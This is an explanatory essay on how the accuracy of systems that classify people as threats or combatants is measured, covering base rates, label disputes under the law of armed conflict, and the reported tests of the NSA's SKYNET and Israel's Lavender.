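# Measuring the accuracy of systems that classify people as threats or combatants

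## What does it mean for a threat classifier to be accurate?

Armies, police forces and border agencies sort people into threats and non-threats. A *hostile-intent classifier* is any rule, score or model that does this sorting, whether software or human analysts apply it. Agencies often describe their classifiers as accurate, and critics often disagree. Checking either claim requires comparing the classifier's output with whether each person was actually a threat, which is hard to find out.

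Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender, an Israeli military tool that rates people in Gaza for suspected ties to Palestinian armed groups so that the military can label them as targets. Such uses are spreading. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) calls the military adoption of AI a global phenomenon and lists target selection first among the decisions affected.

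A *signature strike* is an attack on people the attacker has not identified, chosen because their behaviour matches a pattern linked to militants. It requires no software. A CNN report carried by KRDO compares the American signature strikes in the Middle East with the current attacks on boats off Latin America. *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the boat attacks had killed at least 231 people in 69 strikes by September 2026. Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials saw no need to identify the people on board and had only to show a connection to a listed group.

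Police forces keep lists of people they consider likely to offend, and some scan crowds for faces on a watchlist. Border agencies run airline booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), through automated checks.

### Scores, thresholds and labels

Many classifiers add up signs. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, gives an invented example with ten signs, each of which alone makes a person only slightly more likely to be a lawful target. A person who shows all ten has a 90 per cent probability of being a target; for a person who shows nine, the probability may fall to 80 or 75 per cent. This combined figure is the person's *score*, and the agency sets a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a person. Simple rules have thresholds too. Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* describes a rule that marks any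 object flying towards the observer at more than 300 knots, a speed airliners often exceed, as a possible incoming threat.

A *label* is the category that somebody has recorded for a person, such as combatant, civilian or threat. Developers train and score a model using labels they treat as correct, which are called the *ground truth*. People make these labels, although the term suggests a fact about the world. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) describes how workers created the first training data for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, by sorting 150,000 images by hand into 38 categories. One category was "ISIS pickup truck". An annotator can see a pickup truck in an image but has to infer that it belongs to ISIS.

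The choice of label limits what a test can measure. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven was right if the label is "vehicle", but whether it was right if the label is "vehicle carrying fighters" is disputed, and a score for detecting vehicles cannot settle that dispute. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

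As Suchman points out, "precision" in military statements almost always means that a weapon hits the point it was aimed at. That does not establish whether the person there was a legitimate target. In statistics, a threat classifier's *precision* concerns whether the people it flags are actually threats.

### The two-by-two table

With a threshold and a set of true labels, every person falls into one of four cells.

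| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | Miss, or false negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four counts. They differ in what they divide by.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of non-threats whom the system wrongly flags |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | Share of real threats whom the system does not flag |
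| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged people who are real threats |
| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | Share of all people whom the system sorts correctly |
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | Share of real threats in the population screened |

A public claim of "accuracy" may refer to any of the first four. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) calls the force's face-scanning system accurate because its false alert rate was 0.0003 per cent, or ten false alerts among more than three million faces, which is in effect a false positive rate. The South East Londoner, a regional news site, reports from deployment records that the rate of false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. This must be a share of alerts, or one minus the precision, because 0.56 per cent of three million faces would be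 about 17,000 false alerts, not ten. Both figures may be correct, though one is nearly two thousand times the other, and neither includes wanted people who walked past the cameras without setting off an alert.

Legal writing needs the same care, because some authors use "rate of false positives" to mean the share of flagged people who are innocent. Wolf uses the term in two senses in one article. Wolf first defines it as statisticians do, as the share of non-targets who are flagged. Later, Wolf supposes that people who show every sign of being a target have a 99 per cent probability of being one, and concludes that the rate of false positives is 1 in 100, which is the share of flagged people who are not targets.

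The gap between the two readings can be large. Suppose a system screens a million people, 20,000 of them members of an armed group, and finds half of the members. If 1 in 100 of the people it flags is innocent, it wrongly flags about 100 people. If it flags 1 in 100 of the innocent, it wrongly flags 9,800, and nearly half the people on its list are innocent. A post from the Lieber Institute at West Point treats the ten per cent "error rate" reported for Lavender as the share of the list that was wrongly flagged. Whether that reading is correct depends on how the army tested the system.

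### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose a city of one million people contains 100 would-be attackers, and a test correctly classifies 99 per cent of attackers and 99 per cent of non-attackers. It flags 99 of the 100 attackers, but it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. Of the 10,098 people flagged, 99 are attackers, so the precision is about 1 per cent.

A person flagged by a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate may still be unlikely to be a threat if threats are rare. Many people expect the chance to be 99 per cent, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* illustrates it with a medical test. When one person in a thousand has the disease and the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 9 per cent chance of being ill. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate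 Fallacy and PNR* uses the example of a city of a million people to criticise the screening of air passengers.

If only the number of attackers changes, the test's false positive rate and miss rate both stay at 1 per cent, but its precision ranges from almost zero to over 90 per cent.

| Attackers per million | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
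| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

When threats are rare, false positives far outnumber true positives unless the false positive rate *f* is about as small as the base rate *b*. Schneier's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* works through the calculation for FAST, an American programme that tried to detect hostile intent in travellers. If one person in a million is a terrorist, even a system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time flags about 99 innocent people for each terrorist it finds.

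Moving the threshold changes all the error rates at once. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a lie detector test. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than the evidence supported for any lie detector. At that level, a randomly chosen spy would score as more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The counts below are the council's, and the percentages are calculated from them.

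| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies flagged, of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees flagged, of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 80% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 99.5% |

The strict setting has higher overall accuracy, but it misses eight of the ten spies. A procedure that flagged nobody would score even higher, at 99.9 per cent. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless when threats are rare, and a figure such as "99 per cent accurate" means little unless the person citing it says which cells of the table were used to calculate it.

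Agencies usually answer that a person checks every flag, and such a check does raise precision. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates the outcomes for a weapon that engages only when the operator and the machine both judge a target to be unprotected. A protected person is harmed only if both are wrong, but a lawful target escapes if either is wrong. In the city of a million, a reviewer who rejects nine in ten of the wrong flags and one in ten of the right ones leaves a list of about 1,000 innocent people and 89 attackers, which raises precision from 1 to 8 per cent. This improvement assumes that the reviewer has some independent means of spotting errors. Wolf warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's proposal too much, and a reviewer who defers to the software removes few of its mistakes.

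The calculation also depends on the false positive rate staying the same when a system moves to a new place, but the rate will often change. Just Security's article notes that digging beside a road at night may look like planting a bomb, but in some countries road crews work at night because it is cooler. A rule that flags night digging would flag many more innocent people in those countries than elsewhere.

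Real programmes also show the effect of rarity, though less neatly. In Austria, according to epicenter.works, the passenger data office received 7.6 million records in the first months of its scheme and got about 3,430 hits a week that needed checking. It reported 51 confirmed matches. If that pace held for ten weeks, roughly one hit in 700 was a confirmed match. Across the European Union, a larger share of hits appears to be correct. The EDPB, the EU's data protection board, cites 2019 figures showing that automated processing flagged 0.59 per cent of the passengers whose data authorities had collected. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* reports that the court noted that five in six of the people flagged were wrongly identified. If both figures describe the same traffic, the false positive rate was about 0.5 per cent and precision about 17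 per cent. Precision was only 1 per cent in the invented city, probably because the EU screening also looks for serious crime, which is more common than terrorism.

In a smaller case at London stations, British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false positive rate was about 1 in 330,000, almost the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but precision was zero. One alert is too few to judge a system by, and the result doesn't show whether no wanted person passed the cameras or some did and the system missed them.

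### When the true answer is missing

These calculations require knowing who the attackers are. Developers normally train a classifier on part of their labelled data and test it on the rest. This works if the test labels are correct and the people in the test data resemble those the system will classify in use. For hostile-intent classifiers, one or both conditions usually fail because people disagree about what the label means, or because the true answer can be observed for only some people or for nobody.

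People can agree on the facts about someone and still disagree about whether he is a threat. Suppose one man carries a gun to protect his livestock and another drives supplies for an armed group one day a week. Whether either counts as a threat, or as a combatant in law, is a judgment. The National Research Council found the same problem in polygraph security screening, where no agency had stable agreement on what made an answer truthful. The accuracy of a watchlist also depends on what its label means. At the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, the Metropolitan Police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions. All 30 stops were correct if the label means "on the register", but only three were if it means "breaking the conditions".

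Held-out testing cannot reveal that the labels are wrong, because the same people or rules produced both the training and test labels. If analysts record everyone who often changes phones as a militant, a model that learns to flag those people will get an excellent score. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) makes the general point that a test score may reflect consistency with the labelling process more than predictive validity. Dropping doubtful cases does not help either. *Split the Labor* (2026), which tests software that interprets evidence, removed every case whose correct answer was "not determinable" and acknowledged that the resulting precision holds only for cases with a determinable answer. For a target list, the dropped cases would be the ones most likely to be misclassified.

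Sometimes the definition of a combatant is clear, but the facts about a particular person are unavailable. A dead man may have carried no papers, and nobody may have investigated whether he belonged to the group. In the boat strikes, by Jacobs's account, officials admitted that they did not know the identities of everyone they had killed. Without verified labels to test against, testers tend to use a *proxy label*, a recorded event such as an arrest or an earlier suspicion that stands in for the fact of interest. The test then measures how well the classifier predicts arrests or suspicions. Polygraph research shows that this can inflate measured accuracy. The National Research Council judged that field studies very probably overstated accuracy, partly because they often lacked an independent determination of the truth and partly because some examiners already knew the evidence in the case.

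In policing, the truth is more often known for only some people. Officers question the people the system flags and learn something about them, but learn nothing about the rest. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*. In the city of a million, suppose that police investigate all 10,098 flagged people and establish the truth about each. Their files would then contain 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent people, all of them flagged. The miss rate computed from these files would be zero, and would still be zero if the test had missed 60 attackers instead of one. The false positive rate would be 100 per cent, because the files include no innocent people whom the test cleared. Of the three measures, only precision would be correct. Testing on a random held-out part of the files would not solve the problem, because that part would also lack the people who were not flagged.

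Intent is also hard to label because it concerns an act that has not happened yet. The correct label depends on whether the person would have attacked if left alone. When police stop a real attacker in time, no attack follows, and the record looks the same as it does for an innocent person stopped by mistake. A tester who labels people by whether they went on to attack will count attackers whom police stopped in time as false positives.

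In medicine, acting on a forecast can make it appear correct. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest, whose potential for recovery can be observed only if doctors continue life support. If doctors withdraw support because they expect no recovery, the patient dies and the forecast appears to have been right. A lethal strike on a suspected attacker leaves even less evidence, because the person does nothing afterwards whether the suspicion was right or wrong.

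## Who decides whether a person was a combatant or a threat?

Someone has to apply a rule to decide whether a man who drives supplies for an armed group one day a week is a combatant, and lawyers disagree about the rule. They would still disagree even if investigators could account for every trip he made.

In war, the attacking force usually decides twice whether a person was a combatant or a threat. A commander decides before an attack that the target is lawful, and analysts from the same force later decide whom the attack killed. Journalists, human rights organisations and occasionally courts make their own assessments, but they often lack the intelligence the attacker relied on.

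### Members, civilians and participants

Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, a party may aim attacks at the other side's fighters but not at civilians. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines civilians according to the type of conflict. In a war between states, everyone is a civilian except members of the armed forces and people in a *levée en masse*, a spontaneous armed rising against an approaching invader. In a conflict with a non-state group, everyone is a civilian except members of the state's armed forces and members of an *organised armed group*, meaning the group's fighting wing, not its political or humanitarian branches.

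Civilians have protection from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties use this phrase without defining it. Between 2003 and 2008 the ICRC held five meetings, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, to work out what it means. The resulting guidance states the ICRC's own view, which does not bind states and does not always match the majority opinion among the experts. An act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three of these criteria:

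1. *Threshold of harm.* The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction among protected people or objects.
2. *Direct causation.* There is a direct causal link between that harm and the act, or between the harm and a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
3. *Belligerent nexus.* The specific purpose of the act is to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

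An unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and phones targeting information to an attacking air force would probably meet all three criteria. So would someone who loads bombs onto an aircraft for a particular attack, even if the aircraft leaves the next day. Someone who moves the same bombs from a factory to a storehouse, for unspecified later use, would not. A drone camera might record nearly the same scene in both bomb-handling cases, because they differ in how the bombs are meant to be used.

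The ICRC considers a person a member of an armed group if he has a *continuous combat function*, meaning a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. Someone the group has recruited, trained and equipped to fight can qualify before his first attack. Recruiters, trainers, financiers, propagandists and arms smugglers do not qualify unless they also participate directly in hostilities. Family ties or a loose affiliation do not make someone a member.

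The two kinds of status also last for different lengths of time. A civilian who joins in an attack loses protection while preparing for it, carrying it out and returning from it, then regains that protection. A member of an armed group has no protection until he gives up the combat role, which he can do without announcing it, for example by moving away for good and returning to civilian life. Because a person's status can change in these ways, a label such as "combatant" is incomplete without the date it applies to.

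Melzer also argues that a civilian's repeated participation in the past does not reliably predict what that civilian will do next, and that such a prediction cannot justify a continuing loss of protection. A classifier that forecasts attacks would therefore not be estimating legal status, even if its forecasts were good. Repeated participation can still be evidence of membership if the circumstances show that the person had a lasting combat role.

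A civilian can sometimes be a lawful target. Israel's High Court of Justice held in 2006 that members of independent Palestinian armed groups were civilians, but that a member who had made such a group his "home" and committed a chain of attacks lost his immunity from attack for the whole chain, including the rests between attacks. In a dataset that records only "combatant" or "civilian", an attack on such a member would count as an error, even though the ruling could permit it.

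### The broader American reading

According to *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017), the Pentagon's Law of War Manual allows all members of a non-state armed group to be targeted, including those in support roles, and civilians can lose protection through activities that sustain combat as well as by fighting.

The main argument for this reading is that an army's cooks and clerks are lawful targets, so it seems odd to protect those of the group fighting that army. The ICRC's guidance instead compares the group's cooks and clerks to civilian contractors, who remain civilians even when they accompany an army. An army's own cook differs from a contractor's cook mainly in being formally enrolled, and armed groups seldom enrol anyone formally. Learning more about a group's cook would therefore not show which comparison is right.

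In 2016 the American government described how it judged membership when counting deaths from its counterterrorism strikes. The Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* lists three considerations among others:

- how far the person performs functions for the group like those that members of a country's armed forces traditionally perform;
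- whether the person carries out orders or gives them to others in the group;
- whether the person has done things that "reliably connote meaningful integration into the group".

The statement's definition of "non-combatant" excludes anyone who belongs to a party to the conflict, takes a direct part in hostilities or is targetable in national self-defence. It does not list the acts that make a person targetable in self-defence, so analysts have to use their own judgment. The ICRC's guidance has no equivalent category. The statement also denies that the government treats every man of military age near a target as a combatant.

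The government counted fewer non-combatant deaths than outside organisations did. The Director of National Intelligence suggests that the government may have reliable information that some people whom others count as non-combatants were combatants. That may well be true of particular people, but a broader definition of membership would also lower the government's count. Readers cannot tell from the published totals how much of the gap comes from better information and how much from the definition.

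"Threat" is a broader term than "combatant" or "participant". A civilian may seriously endanger public security without taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, the rules of law enforcement and self-defence then govern the use of force. A system could therefore correctly identify someone as dangerous but wrongly list them as a military target.

### The presumption in cases of doubt

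A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions says that in wars between states, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must presume that he is. The ICRC also applies this rule to conflicts with armed groups, and extends it to doubt about whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities.

The United States long rejected a legal presumption that people are civilians. Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War* quotes the 2016 edition of the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, which stated that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The 2015 edition had presented this as customary international law, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's blog. Since 2023 the manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates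 that they are military objectives. Another Articles of War post calls the change a reversal of the Pentagon's longstanding position.

Neither version of the rule sets a numerical threshold. Melzer writes that the standard is less strict than in a criminal trial and depends on the intelligence available, how urgent the situation is and the harm that a wrong decision would cause. Two commanders could therefore both follow the presumption and still set very different thresholds on the same scoring system.

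The presumption of civilian status also affects scoring, because a tester has to decide how to count unresolved cases. Suppose an investigation into 100 deaths identifies 30 fighters and 10 civilians but cannot establish the status of the other 60. Precision is 75 per cent if the tester drops the unresolved cases, 90 per cent if they count as fighters and 30 per cent if they count as civilians. Applying the presumption gives 30 per cent, but this is only a minimum, because the presumption is a rule about how to act under doubt and some of the 60 may have been fighters.

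The 2016 American statement formally follows the presumption, since its non-combatant figures include deaths where there was "an insufficient basis" for calling the person a combatant. The protection this gives depends on how readily the reviewers admit that their evidence is insufficient.

### From a legal class to a person in a place

A force that attacks people from a list makes several decisions before each attack, and each can go wrong in a different way. Wolf separates these decisions into stages.

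The first stage is *legal qualification*, in which the force decides which classes of people or objects, such as "all active members of group X", are lawful targets. Wolf finds no indication that Lavender played a substantial part in this stage. People had probably already decided that operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were lawful targets, and the software searched for individuals who fit that description.

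The American attacks on boats may be an example of an error in qualification. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls the killings extrajudicial executions and says the attacks distort the rules on the use of force in law enforcement. If so, proving that everyone on board was a smuggler would not justify the attacks, because the military could not lawfully attack smugglers as a class.

The next stage is *classification*, which assigns each person to the class or leaves them out. The force must first choose a method, such as soldiers who meet people face to face, analysts who read files, or software whose proposals an analyst approves. It must also choose which features to look for, and Wolf distinguishes two types of feature.

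A *legally determinative feature* is the very thing that makes someone a lawful target. If carrying munitions for an armed group makes people targetable, a system that detects them carrying munitions uses a determinative feature. A *proxy feature* only tends to accompany the thing that matters. A uniform is one, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of an army and not because of their clothes. (A proxy feature is an input to the classifier, whereas a proxy label stands in for the answer against which a tester scores it.)

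Uniforms are an excellent proxy for combatant status in a war between armies that enforce them. Members of armed groups often wear none, so analysts combine many weak signs. The press has reported that the signs used in Gaza include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. None of these makes anyone a lawful target. War may also weaken them as evidence. Human Rights Watch points out that people in conflict zones may change numbers or devices in an emergency, so a link between phone changes and militancy that held before a war may not hold once large numbers of civilians are displaced.

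Whether a feature settles a person's status depends on the definition in use. Wolf's munitions carrier is a clear target if transporting munitions always counts as direct participation in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, transport counts when it serves a specific attack, but smuggling weapons for general use does not.

A classifier can also learn a mistaken definition from its training labels. Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups" and has detained people for belonging to them. It warns that a tool like Lavender would produce biased output if its training data used similarly broad definitions, but it does not establish that the military used such definitions in the training data.

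The strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 looks like a classification error. It reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays American press reports of what Pentagon investigators found. The military had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and in 2019 American analysts noted the change of use in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

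According to the same reports, some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. On this account, the attackers hit the site they intended to hit, but their record of what it was had gone out of date. Outsiders cannot yet check the Pentagon's findings in full. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

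The last stage is *identification and location*, in which the force finds the listed person or object and confirms that it has found the right one. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war was an error at this stage. Nobody had judged the embassy a lawful target, but the attackers mistook it for another building. When the target is a person, errors usually come from the phone. Where's Daddy?, an Israeli tool, tracks phones and alerts operators when a listed person arrives at a place such as the family home, but somebody else may be carrying the phone.

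Wolf observes that soldiers who meet someone face to face normally need to establish only whether he is a member of the group or whether he is the particular man they are looking for. A force that works from a database needs to establish both, and the errors accumulate. Suppose that 90 per cent of the people on a list are members, and that the person the force finds is the listed one 90 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent and people found by mistake are almost never members, about 81 per cent of those attacked are members, compared with the 90 per cent found by testing the list alone.

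### One list under three definitions

Suppose a classifier flags 100 people in a region where an armed group also runs the local administration. Investigators later learn everything about them. The 100 are 40 fighters, 20 police officers, 10 civil defence workers, 20 former members who left years ago and 10 relatives of fighters. The police officers belong to the armed group and handle its discipline and paperwork, but they do not fight. The civil defence workers put out fires and dig people out of rubble for the administration.

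Three testers score the list. The first counts only people with a lasting combat role, as the ICRC does. The second counts anyone with a role in the armed group, which is close to the American reading if the officers' work resembles that of an army's military police. The third counts anyone who has ever belonged to the group or worked for its administration. This is wider than either legal reading, but a security agency might well keep a file of such people.

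| | People | Lasting combat role | Any role in the armed group | Any past or present membership or job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Police officers | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civil defence workers | 10 | No | No | Yes |
| Former members | 20 | No | No | Yes |
| Relatives | 10 | No | No | No |
| **Precision** | | **40%** | **60%** | **90%** |

Every column uses the same classifier, list and facts. Widening the definition can never lower the precision of a fixed list, because everyone correctly flagged under the narrower definition still counts as correct. An agency could therefore raise its published precision without removing anyone from the list.

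The miss rate may rise at the same time. If the region has 400 fighters, the first tester will count 360 misses, or 90 per cent. If 1,800 people there meet the third definition, the third tester will count 1,710 misses, or 95 per cent. A precision figure is hard to interpret unless the agency publishes the definition its testers used, including how they counted former members.

### Wrong answers, wrong definitions and reasonable mistakes

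The ten relatives were misclassified under all three definitions, and any competent test would find those errors. The civil defence workers were misclassified only if the third definition is wrong. A tester who has adopted that definition will count their classifications as correct, and a larger sample or a better model will not change this. Lawyers, courts and governments have to decide whether the definition is right before anyone calculates a score.

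A wrong label also differs from an unreasonable decision, because the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If three apparently independent sources tell a commander that a man leads an armed cell, and all three are lying, attacking him may be lawful but still counts as a false positive. A reckless attack, such as bombing a house on a guess, counts as a true positive if it happens to kill a fighter.

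An official finding that an attack was lawful does not show that the dead were combatants, partly because the duty to verify a target covers only what is feasible. Wolf explains that states may weigh the military disadvantages of a check, such as delay or missed targets, against the civilian lives it would save. A force might therefore lawfully skip the one check that would have exposed its mistake. At Minab, a legal inquiry would have to determine whether a note in an unconnected system was reasonably available to those who planned the strike, but the strike counts as an error in measuring accuracy simply because the building was a school.

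### Whether there is always a fact to find

For some labels, there may be no fact that makes them right or wrong. A polygraph examiner who calls a spy loyal is wrong, whether or not anyone finds out, but the supply driver's case seems different. No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities, and Melzer acknowledges that neither state practice nor international court decisions provide a clear interpretation. Two lawyers who agree on every detail of the driver's trips could still disagree about whether he could lawfully be attacked on a Monday, and no further investigation would settle it. A system's score against such labels would then measure its agreement with whoever wrote them.

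One reply is that a disputed legal question may still have a correct answer, and that a competent court, or states acting together, can give a binding one. A ruling helps once it exists, but until then a tester who needs a label has to choose between the competing legal interpretations.

A stronger reply is that many cases are clear under every definition. Someone firing at soldiers in battle is taking a direct part in hostilities, and a child in a classroom is not. In the invented list, all three testers agree on 50 of the 100 people, made up of the 40 fighters and the 10 relatives. Precision must therefore lie between 40 and 90 per cent, whichever definition is right. This range is wide, but it rules out a claim of 95 per cent. If the testers had agreed on 95 of the 100 people, the range would have been only five points wide, and the choice of definition would have made little difference.

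For real systems, the width of the range depends on whom they flag. Proxy features are most useful to armies where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians. In such places, police officers, part-time helpers and former members are likely to share many of the fighters' contacts and habits. Disputed cases may therefore be more common on a list compiled by software than among people soldiers see carrying weapons.

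## What did the reported tests of SKYNET and Lavender measure?

Agencies rarely publish test results for systems that classify people as threats. The figures for SKYNET come from a leak, and those for Lavender come from a journalist's interviews. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers, and NSA analysts reported a false positive rate as low as 0.008 per cent. Lavender is an Israeli tool that rates people in Gaza. About 90 per cent of the people it flagged were reportedly classified correctly, a measure called precision. Because the two figures measure different things, a reader cannot use them to tell which system was better.

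### SKYNET and the seven known phones

The NSA's *SKYNET* is a slide presentation dated 5 June 2012 that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The analysts had a few phones linked to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they wanted to find other people who used phones in similar ways. They used metadata, which records a phone's calls and locations but not the content of the calls, to calculate 80 features for each phone, including measures of travel and incoming calls. They searched about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

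The test worked as follows:

1. The analysts set aside one of seven phones linked to known couriers.
2. They trained a classifier on the other six, using random Pakistani phones as examples of non-couriers.
3. They scored the phone they had set aside, which the classifier had not seen.
4. They repeated this until each of the seven phones had had its turn.
5. They compared the seven scores with those of 100,000 random Pakistani phones, assuming that none of these belonged to a courier.

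They then set the threshold so that the classifier missed half of the known phones, and counted how many random phones scored above it.

The analysts' first classifier measured how close each phone was to the average of the known courier phones, called the *centroid*. In early experiments its equal error rate, the point at which the false alarm rate and the miss rate match, was between 10 and 20 per cent. The classifier did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the NSA or its closest allies. A false alarm rate therefore depends on which non-threats the testers choose for comparison. Couriers are presumably easier to tell apart from foreign visitors than from Pakistanis who travel for work.

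The analysts next tried a *random forest*, a method in which many decision trees vote on each case. It flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. To get more training examples, they collected phone numbers from NSA reports containing the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. After they added these to the training data, the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

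| Classifier | False alarm rate at 50% misses | Flagged, of 100,000 random phones | Flagged, if applied to 55 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50,000 | 27.5 million |
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 20,000 | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| Random forest with added phones | 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

The last two columns are calculated from the NSA's rates. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which cannot be learned from the test. If there were 1,000, a classifier that missed half would flag 500 of them and either 99,000 or 4,400 other people, depending on its false-positive rate.

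| Couriers among 55 million phones | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

Treating all the random phones as innocent was a reasonable shortcut, and it probably made the classifier look slightly less accurate than it was. If 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include about two of them, and the classifier would flag about one. One of the eight phones counted as false alarms might have belonged to a real courier. Statisticians call such data positive-unlabelled, because some threats are known and everyone else's status is unknown.

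### How little seven phones can establish

The miss rate is the weakest part of the test because it is based on only seven phones. Each phone accounts for about 14 percentage points, and the threshold for missing half of them depends on the score of the middle phone. If the seven were a random sample of all couriers' phones, the true miss rate at that threshold would be between 18 and 82 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if the classifier had found all seven, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 41 per cent.

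The false alarm rate is also uncertain, even though it comes from 100,000 phones. A different set of seven couriers would have given a different threshold, and a different number of random phones would have scored above it. Even with the threshold fixed, only eight random phones scored above it, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 16 phones per 100,000, or from 1,900 to 8,700 in the full population.

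The NSA had already linked the seven phones to couriers, so they were not a random sample either, and the test doesn't show how well the classifier would find couriers who behaved differently or had avoided notice. The slides also show the known phones in two groups, labelled as remote and local communications, and the phones within each group mostly resembled one another. When the analysts set aside one phone for testing, similar ones probably remained in the training data. The NSA counted phones rather than people, so if one courier used two of the phones, the classifier could have been trained on his habits from one and tested on the other.

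The analysts also charted the results of six versions of the classifier on the same seven phones. When the best of several versions is chosen by its score on so few cases, that score tends to overstate how well the version will do on new cases.

The *mean reciprocal rank*, another statistic in the slides, got worse when the analysts added the extra training phones. It averages one divided by each known phone's position in the ranking, so higher values are better. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14, while the false alarm rate improved more than twentyfold. This can happen because the mean reciprocal rank depends mainly on the best-ranked known phones, while the false alarm rate depends on the middle-ranked one. With seven known phones, a single first place would have given an average of at least 1/7, so neither random forest ever ranked a known courier above all the random phones.

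### Did the NSA test on its training data?

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its article quoted Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, who pointed out that the NSA had very few known terrorists with which to train and test the system. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that Ball also said the NSA's assessment would be worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* took this to mean that the NSA had apparently not tested the system on new data.

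The slides contradict that reading for the seven courier phones. The analysts scored each phone with a classifier trained on the other six. Popular Science describes this procedure in the same article that quotes Ball.

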